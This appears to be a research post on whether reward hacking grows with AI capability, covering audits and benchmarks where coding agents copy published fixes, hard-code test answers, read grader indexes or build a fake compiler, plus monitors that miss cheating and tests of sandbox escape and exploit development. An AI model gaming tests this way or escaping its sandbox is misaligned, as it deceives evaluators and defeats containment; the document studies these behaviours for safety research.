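Jain gives no error rate for the auditor. When Zhong and colleagues used Claude models to monitor cheating on their SWE-bench tasks, the monitors caught only 42% to 65% of it, and some failed to flag cheating when the agent gave a plausible excuse. Copied fixes should be easier to spot, because the search for the fix appears in the agent's commands.

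Cursor then blocked both sources by removing the version history before the agent started and cutting off the internet, except for sites that distribute software packages. Opus 4.8 Max's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%. Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, fell from 74.7% to 54.0%, while the older Opus 4.6 lost less than a point. In September, Anthropic reported 81.2% for Claude Fable 5.1, a newer and more capable model than Opus 4.8. A leaderboard that listed this figure alongside Opus 4.8 Max's unrestricted score of 87.1% would rank the older model higher.

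The audit and the rerun together suggest that Opus 4.8 mostly looked up fixes for tasks it could have solved without them. If the auditor was right that 63% of its successes used a known fix, those successes made up about 55 points of its 87.1% score. Blocking retrieval lowered the score by only 14 points, so the model could apparently have solved about three-quarters of those tasks on its own.

### The trend across generations

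Cursor ran the same comparison on SWE-bench Multilingual, which has 300 problems in nine programming languages. These are the scores for six models, with each Claude and GPT model at the highest effort setting Jain lists for it:

| Model | Open access | Retrieval blocked | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.33% | 76.06% | 0.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 84.80% | 80.47% | 4.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 91.16% | 82.03% | 9.1 |
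| GPT-5.4 | 79.00% | 75.20% | 3.8 |
| GPT-5.5 | 77.80% | 74.40% | 3.4 |
| Composer 2.5 | 79.15% | 71.60% | 7.5 |

Across the three Opus versions, the gap grew along with the blocked score, which is the better measure of ability here. Opus 4.8 led Opus 4.6 by 14.8 points with open access but by only 6.0 with retrieval blocked, so about 60% of the apparent progress between them came from access to outside material. The gap also tended to widen as Opus 4.8 worked at higher effort, though not steadily. It was 5.2 points at low effort, 3.8 at high and 9.1 at maximum.

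Jain noted that the GPT models were an exception, with gaps that were generally smaller and didn't grow. But GPT-5.5 scored slightly below GPT-5.4 under both conditions. Since the newer model wasn't more capable on this benchmark, comparing the two gives little evidence of how the gap changes as capability rises.

Comparisons between developers weaken the case that capability is the cause. Composer 2.5 had the lowest score in the table with retrieval blocked and the second-largest gap. On SWE-bench Pro its gap was 20.7 points, the largest in the study, compared with 14.1 for the much stronger Opus 4.8. GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 scored within a point of each other when Cursor blocked retrieval, but their gaps were 3.8 and 0.3 points. Differences in training seem more likely than differences in skill to explain these contrasts.

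Cursor has a commercial interest in the result. Jain recommends benchmarks built from private code and names Cursor's own CursorBench, which Epoch AI says draws its tasks from real sessions in Cursor's editor. But Jain also reported that Cursor's own model had the largest gap on SWE-bench Pro and said the company doesn't treat that model's open-access score as reliable. Cursor would probably have left this out if it were slanting its results.

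Looking up a published fix takes very little hacking skill, so the audit is weak evidence about cyber capability. Opus 4.6 could certainly have done it, since it did much more to recover the BrowseComp answer key. The growth from Opus 4.6 to 4.8 therefore probably reflects a greater tendency to search for the fix.

Capability may still help an agent realise that there is a fix to find. In one run, an agent tried to reproduce a bug from 2019 and couldn't, because its copy of the program was newer than the fix. It inferred that someone had already fixed the bug and went looking for the fix. Agents also attempted more hacks when Cursor told them to work without stopping.

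### Whether looking up a fix is cheating

A programmer who finds an existing fix for a bug would normally use it. Jain's report mentions no rule against doing so, and calls the copying reward hacking because it spoils the benchmark as a measure of coding ability. When NIST, the US standards agency, evaluates models, it similarly counts a solution as cheating if it violates the evaluator's intent, whether or not the model understood or should have understood that intent. Opus 4.8 cheated by that standard, but the audit doesn't show that the model would ignore a user who had asked it to work alone.

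Phan and colleagues tested something closer to that. They gave agents 20 SWE-bench Pro tasks, with access to the version history and the web, and added a sentence saying the task was a work test for a job interview. A judge model then checked for deliberate attempts to find the existing fix.

| Model | Tasks with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 5% |
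| Claude Fable 5.1 | 10% |
| Grok 4.7 | 15% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 50% |
| Kimi K3 | 53% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 68% |

The older GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro also scored 0%, so there is no sign that cheating has risen among OpenAI's models. The samples are small, and a model that cheats on 14% of such tasks would still have about a one-in-twenty chance of not cheating on any of 20. A model that doesn't cheat when fixing bugs can still cheat on other work, as GPT-6 Sol did in all of its creative-writing runs.

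Anthropic's training records for Claude models suggest that how often agents benefit from looking for answers depends heavily on whether the answers are accessible. In the coding environments that Mythos 5.1 shared with other recent models, a classifier flagged attempts to get answers from outside the task's materials in roughly 20% to 28% of episodes, with Mythos 5.1 having the lowest rate. Across a large family of coding environments, such attempts earned reward in only about 0.06% of episodes for Mythos 5.1 and 0.12% to 0.44% for earlier models going back to Opus 4.6. In Cursor's open setup, by contrast, agents could find many of the answers by searching the web.

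## EvilGenie, SpecBench and other tests with flat, falling or mixed trends

ImpossibleBench gave agents tasks they couldn't pass honestly, and Cursor's agents could find published fixes for many of the bugs they had to repair. Other researchers have tested agents on coding and tool-use tasks that agents can mostly complete without cheating. On these tasks, the link between capability and hacking is weaker, and in some tests the stronger models hack less.

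A lower rate might mean that newer models are less willing to cheat, or only that they can now do the tasks without cheating. In the second case, they would still cheat on harder tasks, which a fixed test doesn't contain.

### EvilGenie's clear and ambiguous problems

*EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2026) took 154 hard problems from LiveCodeBench and made them easy to cheat on. The agent had ten minutes to work in a folder containing the problem, a solution template, a testing script and most of the test cases with their expected answers. It could read and edit all of these files. The researchers withheld up to ten test cases per problem.

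They counted it as a hack when an agent wrote answers to particular test cases into the program or changed the tests to make them easier to pass. A separate category covered "heuristic" solutions, such as a program that solves small inputs properly but returns the same guess for every large one.

Nine of the problems are ambiguous. Their tests reject some valid answers or contradict the problem's description, so a few of these problems are almost impossible to pass honestly. The researchers ran three commercial coding agents and had a person review every solution that a judge model or another automated check flagged:

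| Agent and model | Clear problems solved honestly | Hacks on 145 clear problems | Heuristic solutions on clear problems | Hacks on 9 ambiguous problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex (GPT-5) | 77.2% | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Claude Code (Claude Sonnet 4) | 42.1% | 3 | 30 | 3 |
| Gemini CLI (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 58.6% | 1 | 0 | 2 |

Claude Code hacked 3 clear problems and Codex hacked 1, but Claude Code also failed to solve far more of them honestly (84, compared with 33 for Codex). As a share of those problems, the hacking rates are similar, at 3.6% for Claude Code and 3.0% for Codex. If heuristic solutions count as hacks, the rates rise to 39% and 6%. The comparison therefore depends mostly on whether a partial solution that passes some tests is cheating or a reasonable best effort.

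Gabor and colleagues then ran ten models in one standard setup, with GPT-5 as the only judge, and plotted each model's hacking rate against the share of problems it solved. Claude Sonnet 3.7 hacked clear problems far more than the other models. On ambiguous problems, OpenAI's o4-mini and GPT-5 had higher rates. Among Anthropic's reasoning models, hacking fell on both kinds of problem as the solve rate rose. Across all developers, there was no significant trend over time.

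GPT-5 hacked four of nine problems, but almost none of ImpossibleBench's altered LiveCodeBench tasks. Gabor and colleagues suggest that a model is more willing to hard-code a valid answer other than the expected one than a plainly wrong answer. ImpossibleBench's instruction to stop and report faulty tests probably also contributed to the difference. With only nine problems, GPT-5's result is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 14% to 79%.

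EvilGenie counts failed hacks, which a benchmark that counts only passing programs would miss. Two of Claude Code's three hacks on clear problems failed the visible tests.

### SpecBench's gap between visible and hidden tests

*SpecBench*, from the company Weco AI, shows the clearest fall with capability, but it is weak evidence about exploit discovery. Agents had to build 30 pieces of software from scratch. The smallest was a parser for a simple data format, with about 1,500 lines in the reference version, and the largest was an operating system kernel, with about 110,000. The visible tests checked features one at a time, and the hidden tests combined them. The benchmark's measure of reward hacking is

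Δ = visible pass rate − hidden pass rate.

Almost every model passed nearly all the visible tests, so Δ was close to 100% minus the hidden pass rate. A chart of Δ against capability therefore mostly shows how often the finished software fails the hidden tests.

One agent built a database that passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones. The agent had written separate code for each type of command, and those parts couldn't share the information that a combined query needs. The researchers don't regard this kind of failure as deliberate hacking. It was the most common kind they found, and weaker models produced more of it.

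Deliberate exploits were rare, though one was extreme. Codex was asked to write a compiler and instead produced a program that recognised the visible test programs and returned stored outputs. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the run, Codex had written a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The search program managing the run chose the fake compiler because it scored higher on the visible tests, so the model was only partly responsible for the final submission.

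A large gap between visible and hidden test scores can also appear when nobody games the visible tests. The researchers ran their tests on a compiler that Claude Opus 4.6 had built under human supervision for a different project. It passed 97.8% of the visible tests and 83.3% of the hidden ones, a gap of 14.5 points. Most of its failures came from accepting invalid programs, an error that the tests used during its development did not check for.

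MMLU is also a poor measure of capability here. It is a multiple-choice exam on academic and professional subjects, and the study calls it a "coarse proxy". Knowing more about law or chemistry doesn't help an agent keep a 50,000-line program consistent. Leading models also have similar scores near the top of the exam, which makes them hard to rank. Opus 4.6 was one of the strongest models in the study, yet it had average gaps of roughly 43 to 48 points in Claude Code.

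The gap grew with task size. Its 90th percentile rose by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in the length of the reference program, although length explained only about a fifth of the variation. If developers give stronger models bigger projects, the problems SpecBench measures could persist or grow in practice even as scores on its current tasks improve.

### Thirteen models on the Reward Hacking Benchmark

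Kunvar Thaman's *Reward Hacking Benchmark* is better suited to measuring exploits because it records them separately from success. Agents do multi-step tasks in which they process data, investigate logs, speed up programs or reconstruct damaged datasets. The tasks can be solved honestly, but they also contain shortcuts. In one log task, o3 found an index meant for the grader and copied the answer from it in two steps, compared with about eight for the honest route.

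Fixed rules search the record of each run for six kinds of exploit, including using leaked answers, tampering with the evaluation and faking the output of an earlier step. A run can be correct and still contain an exploit. Thaman checked 50 flagged runs by hand and disagreed with the rules on three.

The last two columns give the share of runs with an exploit on the standard tasks and on harder versions of them:

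| Model | Success | Exploits, standard | Exploits, hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 88.5% | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 86.2% | 0.0% | 1.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2 | 82.0% | 0.6% | 3.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 77.8% | 0.6% | 3.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 76.1% | 0.8% | 3.6% |
| GPT-4o | 79.5% | 0.9% | 4.1% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 84.0% | 3.9% | 8.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.2% | 4.6% | 9.7% |
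| o1 | 86.7% | 6.8% | 12.4% |
| o3-mini | 82.6% | 7.1% | 13.8% |
| o4-mini | 84.8% | 8.4% | 15.2% |
| o3 | 87.9% | 11.8% | 19.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 81.2% | 13.9% | 22.3% |

Success rates and standard exploit rates correlate at only about 0.26 across these models. Without the two Claude 4.5 models, the correlation is about 0.61, so a researcher who ran this benchmark before their release could reasonably have concluded that hacking rises with capability.

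Training explains the table better. DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero share an architecture and initial training data, but V3 then learned mainly from worked examples and R1-Zero through RL. R1-Zero's success rate was only 3.4 points higher, but it used exploits about 23 times as often, and its exploit rate was higher on all four kinds of task. Their later training differed in more than the amount of RL, so the comparison doesn't isolate RL as the cause. OpenAI's models show a similar contrast, with exploit rates of 0.9% for GPT-4o and 11.8% for o3.

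Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026), in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, also found more exploitation after RL in four pairs of open models, with average exploit rates 32% to 170% higher. Several of the eight settings involve no coding, such as one in which a sales assistant can reach its quota only by recording an invalid sale. The average increase was 301% in the coding settings and 43% in the others, perhaps because the training used many coding tasks. Some models had also been too weak before RL to get far enough to cheat. RL therefore seems to have raised the models' ability to exploit a task, and perhaps their willingness.

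The same study also varied capability without changing the training, by letting models reason for longer. All six models tested this way had a higher average exploit rate at high reasoning effort than at low effort. But the error bars overlapped for three of them, and every model exploited less with more reasoning in at least one setting. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues call the effect weakly positive, and it is much smaller than the difference between V3 and R1-Zero.

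Thaman's harder tasks have more data, more distractions and tighter limits, but allow the same exploits. A typical honest solution took 23 tool calls instead of 12. No model's exploit rate fell on the harder tasks, and the overall rise was statistically significant, though the small increases for the Claude 4.5 models weren't significant individually. In a separate comparison of task chains, exploits became much more common once a chain reached five steps. The fifth step is the first that the grader checks against hidden data, so an agent may start taking shortcuts when it can't tell whether its work is right, even if it hasn't failed.

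Thaman also closed off many of the exploits by restricting file access, protecting the grader and checking intermediate steps. The average exploit rate fell from 6.5% to 0.8%, while the success rate barely changed, from 83.2% to 82.8%. Success could hold up because, as in Cursor's audit, agents were often taking shortcuts on work they could do. For example, o3 solved the log task honestly once the grader's index was gone.

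### When agents start looking for a shortcut

*Coding or Cheating?* observed agents on 20 repair tasks from three large open-source projects. The agents had no internet access and couldn't edit files, and the project history contained no later changes, so no attempt to find the official fix could succeed. The study counted these attempts, which ranged from searching the project's history for newer versions to scanning the whole computer for a copy of the fix.

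Agents usually began with honest work and started looking for exploits after it stalled. Seven of the eight models attempted an exploit on one LLVM task where scores varied very widely, which the study uses as a sign of difficulty. None did on two tasks where scores varied little. But the study chose all 20 tasks because they were hard, so it gives only limited evidence about easy ones.

The models differed a good deal. The only suspicious action by Claude Opus 4.8, the study's baseline, was querying installed software packages on a task about a build failure, where that is ordinary engineering. Cursor found that the same model retrieved known fixes in most of its successful runs, but a web search could often find the fixes in those tests. Of the two Kimi models, the newer one, K3, searched more. On the ten tasks from FFmpeg and LLVM, Kimi K2.7 Code was flagged only for a package query on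 the build task, while Kimi K3 was flagged on that task and three others.

The study argues that models learned this behaviour in training environments that leaked the answers, and that it isn't a sign of intelligence. In the experiment, models kept searching where there was nothing to find, which fits this explanation, but the experiment didn't examine any model's training.

*Hack-Verifiable Environments* could vary the difficulty of the task and of the exploit separately. It planted answer files and program bugs in text games and automatically recorded when a model used them. It made the games harder by reducing the guesses allowed in Wordle from six to two, adding disks to the Tower of Hanoi and scrambling a sliding puzzle more thoroughly. Most of the five models hacked more as the games got harder.

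Hacking fell when the researchers hid the answer file more deeply. Qwen3.6 Plus and Kimi K2.5 opened the file in every run when the instructions gave its location, but never when they had to find it. Evidently they would use the exploit but didn't find it, so more capable successors with the same tendency to use exploits would hack more.

In the ten-game runs of Wordle, models that had hacked once already knew where the answer was, so their strong tendency to hack again mainly reflects willingness to do so. A test of single short games could therefore greatly understate how often an agent would cheat during a long job.

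Hacking has little connection to skill across the 12 models the benchmark ranks. Average hacking rates ran from 8.5% for GPT-5.4 to 28.5% for Grok 4.1 Fast. The correlation between hacking rate and honest win rate is about 0.33, and it drops to 0.08 without one weak model, Gemma 4 31B. The honest win rate is also a biased measure of skill because it leaves out games in which the model hacked. If a model hacks mainly in games it is losing, this makes it look stronger than it is.

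Harder tasks don't always produce more hacking. *Countdown-Code* (2026) trained small models with RL and tested them on two sets of programming problems. The models hacked less on the harder set, where the highest rate was 14% of the solutions that passed the visible tests. The study's explanation is that successful cheating was also more difficult on the harder problems. During training, though, cheating began around the time real performance stopped improving or dropped, which again suggests that models cheat when honest work stops yielding gains.

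### The displacement hypothesis

Gabor and colleagues couldn't rule out the displacement hypothesis, that newer models still hack at the same rate but on harder tasks. In terms of the exploit-rate formula, the honest solve rate rises on a fixed test, which hides any change in the models' ability or willingness to cheat.

In the hypothetical example for that formula, the weak and strong models had similar exploit rates on ordinary tasks, 3.5% and 3%, because the strong model rarely got stuck. On harder tasks, where the strong model also solved only 30% honestly, its exploit rate would be 21%.

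The hypothesis combines two claims with unequal evidence. One is that a given model hacks more when its task gets harder. Thaman's harder tasks and the text games both support this, and *Breaking Bad* offers some evidence about the cause. Moderately weakening the internal signal associated with a task going badly made Qwen3.6-27B cheat less, but weakening it further made the model read failing tests as passing. In GPT-OSS-20B, the signal didn't distinguish runs that ended in hacking from runs that failed honestly, so being stuck can't be the whole explanation.

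The other claim is that newer models hack at least as much as older ones on tasks that are equally hard for both. GPT-5's results in EvilGenie fit this claim. In Codex, it hacked 1 of 145 clear problems, most of which it could solve, and 4 of 9 ambiguous ones.

Displacement, in which more capable models hack less because they can solve more problems honestly, doesn't explain the results for Anthropic's models well. Their hacking also fell on EvilGenie's ambiguous problems, some of which can't be passed honestly regardless of programming skill. On impossible tasks, Claude Mythos Preview cheated less than the weaker Opus 4.6. Displacement can't cause a fall on tasks that no model can solve, so Anthropic's newer models have probably become less willing to cheat, at least in these tests.

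Thaman's results also limit how much displacement can explain. Opus 4.5 and o3 had almost the same success rate, 88.5% and 87.9%, so they failed to find an honest solution about equally often. Yet o3 used exploits in 11.8% of standard runs and Opus 4.5 in none. On the hard tasks, o3 used exploits in 19.6% of runs and Opus 4.5 in 1.2%.

The hypothesis may not apply to *BAITBENCH* at all. As on RE-Bench, the goal was the best possible score, so the planted shortcuts stayed useful however capable the agent was. Two of the three tasks contained a real pattern that an honest agent could learn, but the shortcuts gave a better score, and judges found hacking in 72.5% and 82.5% of submissions for those tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest hacking rate of seven models, 76.1%, and Kimi K2.5 had the lowest, 20.8%. Kimi's rate was low partly because it recorded no experiments in more than half its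 runs. In the runs where it recorded any, its rate was 46.8%.

Displacement alone does not easily explain how hacking changed on older benchmarks. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) examined five sets of agent tasks and counted a task as hacked if any attempt at it broke the rules. Hacking generally rose from one model release to the next, then dropped with GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, most of all on SWE-bench Pro. If displacement were the main influence, hacking should have declined gradually as models solved more tasks. A rise followed by a sudden drop looks more like the result of a change in training, or in how well models recognise tests. The study treats its rates as descriptive because they also depend on which exploits each task left open.

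### A test that would decide

To test displacement properly, researchers would have to compare models on tasks that are equally hard for each of them. They could first run every model on tasks of adjustable difficulty with the exploits removed, to measure how often it succeeds honestly at each level. They could then add the same exploit at every level and compare hacking rates where the models' honest success rates match, for example at 75%, 50% and 25%. It would be best to compare several generations of models from one developer, since developers differ so much.

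If displacement explains the falling rates, a newer model should hack at least as often as its predecessor at matched levels. If training has made models less willing to cheat, the newer model should hack less at every level, including on impossible tasks. Further runs with instructions that reveal where the exploit is would show whether any difference comes from willingness to use it or skill at finding it.

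Such a study would need many more runs than most studies so far have used. Reliably telling a 10% hacking rate from a 20% rate takes about 200 runs per model at each level. Telling apart rates as low as 0.7% and 2.1%, those of Codex and Claude Code on EvilGenie's clear problems, would take about 1,100. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* already has controls for the difficulty of both the task and the exploit, but its experiment on task difficulty ran each model only ten times per game and level.

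## Vulnerability discovery and sandbox escape as measured skills

An agent's cheating rate depends on both its skill at finding exploits and its willingness to use them. Cybersecurity tests come closer to measuring the skill alone, because the evaluator asks the agent to break into a system and scores it on whether it gets in. The results bear on reward hacking because an agent goes through much the same stages to exploit a grader as to exploit someone else's software:

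| Stage | In a grader | In someone else's software |
|---|---|---|
| Learn how the system works | Read the task files and work out what determines the score | Read the code or probe the running program and work out what it trusts |
| Notice a mistaken assumption | The grader assumes that a right answer came from honest work | The program assumes that its input has the expected form |
| Test it | Submit something that breaks the assumption and see what it scores | Send something that breaks the assumption and see how the program reacts |
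| Turn it into a reliable gain | Get full marks every time | Get access to protected data every time |

The early stages of exploit discovery may need no knowledge of hacking. In one of OpenAI's biology tests, models had to identify which of five proteins would bind to a target, and the instructions didn't say how many would. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that some intermediate model versions inferred from the name of a setting in the test environment that only one would. An intruder looks for similar clues when learning about an unfamiliar network.

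Benchmark builders usually write a grader for a single test and don't expect anyone to attack it, whereas developers of widely used software expect attacks and add defences that limit what an intruder can do with a flaw. Turning a flaw into a working exploit is therefore usually much harder in security work than with a grader, where noticing the flaw often takes most of the effort.

Another difference is that in a hacking test, the evaluator asks for the break-in and gives credit for it. An agent that exploits a grader has no permission, and it gains only if the evaluator doesn't notice. In the exploit-rate formula, asking for a break-in pushes w, the willingness to use an exploit, towards 1. Hacking scores therefore mostly reflect f, the chance of finding an exploit, and don't reliably predict what the same model would do unasked.

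### ExploitGym

*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) measures how well agents turn a known flaw into a working attack. The benchmark, released in May, has 898 tasks based on real flaws. Of these, 520 involve ordinary programs, 185 involve the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome, and 193 involve the kernel, or core, of the Linux operating system.

The agent receives the source code, a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it. It must turn these into an exploit that runs code with unauthorized privileges, and use that to retrieve a hidden string from the target. A judge model then reads the run and checks whether the exploit used the assigned flaw. Two of the researchers labelled 58 runs by hand. A judge based on GPT-5.5 agreed with their labels on all 58, and one based on Claude Opus 4.6 agreed on 56.

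For the main results, agents had two hours per task. The researchers switched off the targets' standard defences and had special access that removed the AI companies' safety filters.

| Model | Retrieved the string | Used the assigned flaw | Share of all tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 226 | 157 | 17.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 210 | 120 | 13.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 65 | 54 | 6.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36 | 15 | 1.7% |
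| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 12 | 1.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9 | 7 | 0.8% |
| GLM-5.1 | 11 | 4 | 0.4% |

The gap between the first two columns of figures comes from runs in which the agent broke in through a flaw other than the assigned one. Usually it found a more useful flaw nearby while studying the assigned one. Less often, it decided the assigned flaw was unusable and searched for another. The same skill therefore produced runs that count as successes in security work but as shortcuts on the benchmark.

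From GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, the number of exploits that used the assigned flaw roughly doubled, while the number that used another flaw rose from 11 to 90. However, Opus 4.6 relied on other flaws more than the stronger Mythos Preview did, using them in more than half of its 36 exploits, compared with 31% of Mythos Preview's. Using another flaw wasn't necessarily cheating, since an agent told to break in may reasonably have thought that any flaw would do.

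Mythos Preview's successful exploits took an average of 55 minutes and about 226 calls to the model, while o3 needed only two steps to copy an answer from the grader's index in the *Reward Hacking Benchmark*. Standard defences stopped a larger share of weaker models' exploits. With these defences on, 45 of Mythos Preview's 157 exploits still worked, as did 21 of GPT-5.5's 120 and 3 of GPT-5.4's 54, but none of the other models' did.

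Even when a model is told to break in, its score depends on more than skill. Opus 4.7 did worse than the older Opus 4.6, and often stopped early after judging a flaw unusable. GPT-5.4 refused 36 tasks on safety grounds. Persistence mattered as well as time. When the researchers extended the limit to six hours, Opus 4.6 made almost no progress after the first 30 minutes, but Mythos Preview was still finding new exploits after two hours.

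Many ExploitGym tasks are also impossible. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reports that the benchmark's creators estimated only 60% to 70% of the flaws allow the required attack. If the true figure is 65%, Mythos Preview solved about 27% of the solvable tasks. The other third gave a skilled hacking agent tasks it could not solve, which is when agents are most inclined to cheat. The July intrusion into Hugging Face began during a run of this benchmark.

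### How fast the skill has grown

In September 2026, OpenAI reported an ExploitGym score of 42.4% for GPT-6 Astra, up from 30.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In November it released GPT-6 Cyber, a version of Astra tuned for security work. GPT-6 Cyber scored 48.5%, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026). If about 65% of the tasks are possible, GPT-6 Cyber solved about three-quarters of those.

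These scores aren't directly comparable with the ones from May because OpenAI tested Astra and Sol on a revised version with 869 tasks and no internet access, and limited how much text the models could produce instead of how long they worked. OpenAI's own scores aren't always consistent either. It reported 39.5% for GPT-5.5-Cyber earlier in the year but only 32.1% for the later GPT-5.6 Cyber, probably because the test conditions changed.

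A model may also have read about old flaws in training. On a similar benchmark, ExploitBench, Astra failed to exploit an assigned flaw, then recalled a different published one and exploited that instead. OpenAI therefore built a test from 20 flaws that became public between June and August 2026, after Astra's training data ended. Astra scored 39.0% on it, while Sol scored 5.5%, or 11.5% with more room to work, so memory can't account for the whole improvement. During the test, Astra also found and used two zero-day vulnerabilities.

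The security company Irregular tested both models on real software and hardware in which nobody had planted a flaw. Astra completed 86 of 226 challenges and Sol 34. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* breaks the results down by difficulty:

| Difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, but OpenAI's own experts did in longer tests where Astra could use up to 64 helper agents. Astra took 29 hours to break out of a browser that lacked some of its usual protections, and another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release. The experts supervised these runs for safety but gave no advice. OpenAI rated Astra's cyber capability "Critical", the first time it had given a model this rating. A model can qualify by finding and exploiting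 zero-day vulnerabilities in many well-defended systems without human help.

Anthropic's models improved more gradually after a large jump in April. On CyScenarioBench, Irregular's test of long, multi-step attacks, Claude Opus 4.8 succeeded in 16.6% of runs, Mythos Preview in 29.2% and its successor Mythos 5 in 36.7%. Sol scored 27% and Astra 59%. In its system card, Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as far ahead of Opus 4.8 at skills such as exploit development but only modestly ahead of Mythos Preview.

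Epoch AI combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks into an index and found Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. Most of those benchmarks measure the ability to exploit flaws, and Epoch AI was less sure that models had become much better at finding them. In May, the number of serious flaws recorded by 21 large organisations was 262% above the 2025 average, but spending on finding flaws had also risen sharply. In curl, a heavily audited program for transferring data, Mythos Preview found only one minor flaw that earlier tools had missed.

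For reward hacking, this distinction matters more than the headline scores. The hard part of exploiting a grader is usually noticing a flaw, and Epoch AI found weaker evidence of a jump in that skill than in exploitation. A model could therefore score several times higher on ExploitGym without getting much better at spotting weaknesses in an ordinary test script.

A newer result is stronger evidence that AI agents have also become better at finding vulnerabilities. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes Zero Energy, a simulated company network that AISI reviewed for weaknesses and where it did not plant a way in. EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra, the newest of the three models tested, completed the attack in all 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra completed it in 11 runs before an infrastructure fault stopped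 the twelfth, and the third model, Sol, never completed it.

The fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that no security team was defending the network and that a setup error gave the model a head start. AISI had also disabled the models' cyber safeguards. Even so, the models found routes that the network's designers hadn't intended. Finding such routes is more like exploiting a carefully built test than turning a given flaw into a working exploit is.

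### SandboxEscapeBench

In March 2026, researchers from Oxford and AISI released SandboxEscapeBench to measure whether agents can escape their sandboxes. *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (Marchand, O Cathain et al., 2026) covers tests on containers, a common and fairly lightweight form of sandbox.

The benchmark has 18 scenarios, each with a different known weakness. The container runs inside an outer sandbox with no known flaws, so an agent that escapes the container is still contained. The agent succeeds if it reads a file outside the container but inside the outer sandbox. The instructions told agents that they were in a container and should try to escape, but not which weakness to use. Each model made five attempts at each scenario, with a limit of 2.5 million tokens, the small pieces of text that language models read and write.

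| Model | Successful attempts |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 50% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 49% |
| GPT-5.2 | 27% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 18% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 16% |

The researchers rated the scenarios from 1 to 5 for difficulty. The largest models did well on levels 1 and 2, which would take a security professional less than half an hour. GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 both succeeded in 40% of attempts at level 3, and no model succeeded at level 4 or 5. The hardest scenarios would take an experienced professional one to two hours, by the estimate in AISI's *Can AI agents escape their sandboxes?*

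The success rate rose roughly with the logarithm of the token budget, so each doubling added about the same number of percentage points. Many attempts cost only about a dollar, so a user could easily afford more tokens or more tries.

These scores went out of date within two months. Mythos Preview escaped at least once in every scenario, including the hardest. It failed in only 14 runs, all of which ended when the sandbox crashed, while Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 Pro and GPT-5.5 each failed in 30 to 32. If each model made the full 90 attempts, Mythos Preview succeeded in about 84% of them and the others in roughly two-thirds. The newer models had budgets of 100 million tokens, 40 times the original budget, so only part of the improvement comes from the models.

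OpenAI has since built a harder test, Sandbox Bench, in which agents attack software modelled on parts of its internal systems. Of the 22 challenges, 21 involve zero-day vulnerabilities. Astra solved 10 challenges and Sol solved 1. The software in the test is only a first layer, and OpenAI relies on further containers and virtual machines around it, which matter more when an agent can get through the first layer.

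All these tests told the models to get out. AISI's summary of SandboxEscapeBench, for example, describes models that escape reliably "when prompted to do so". The results don't measure how often a model would try to leave a sandbox while doing ordinary work, and a model's ability to escape and its tendency to try can move in opposite directions. *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, was better at finding flaws than its predecessor but less inclined to escape from sandboxes in controlled tests.

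### Whether cyber skill is separate from general ability

Anthropic did not train Claude Opus 5 specifically for cyber tasks, and the model's system card says that any cyber skill "likely reflects general capability gains". Opus 5 scored 22.0% on ExploitGym, compared with 1.7% for Opus 4.6 in May. The test conditions weren't identical, but extra time had hardly helped Opus 4.6. If Anthropic is right, general training alone can produce a large gain in cyber skill.

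It doesn't produce all of it, though. Anthropic found Opus 5 better than Opus 4.8 at identifying flaws but far behind Mythos 5 at exploiting them. OpenAI's launch figures for Astra allow a comparison with two broader measures, a composite index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis and Terminal-Bench, a test of computer work done through typed commands:

| Model | ExploitGym | Composite index | Terminal-Bench 4.0 |
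|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 42.4% | 61.2 | 57.9% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 30.4% | 65.7 | 55.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 30.3% | 60.9 | 37.3% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 28.4% | 62.1 | 44.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 22.0% | 63.1 | 52.6% |

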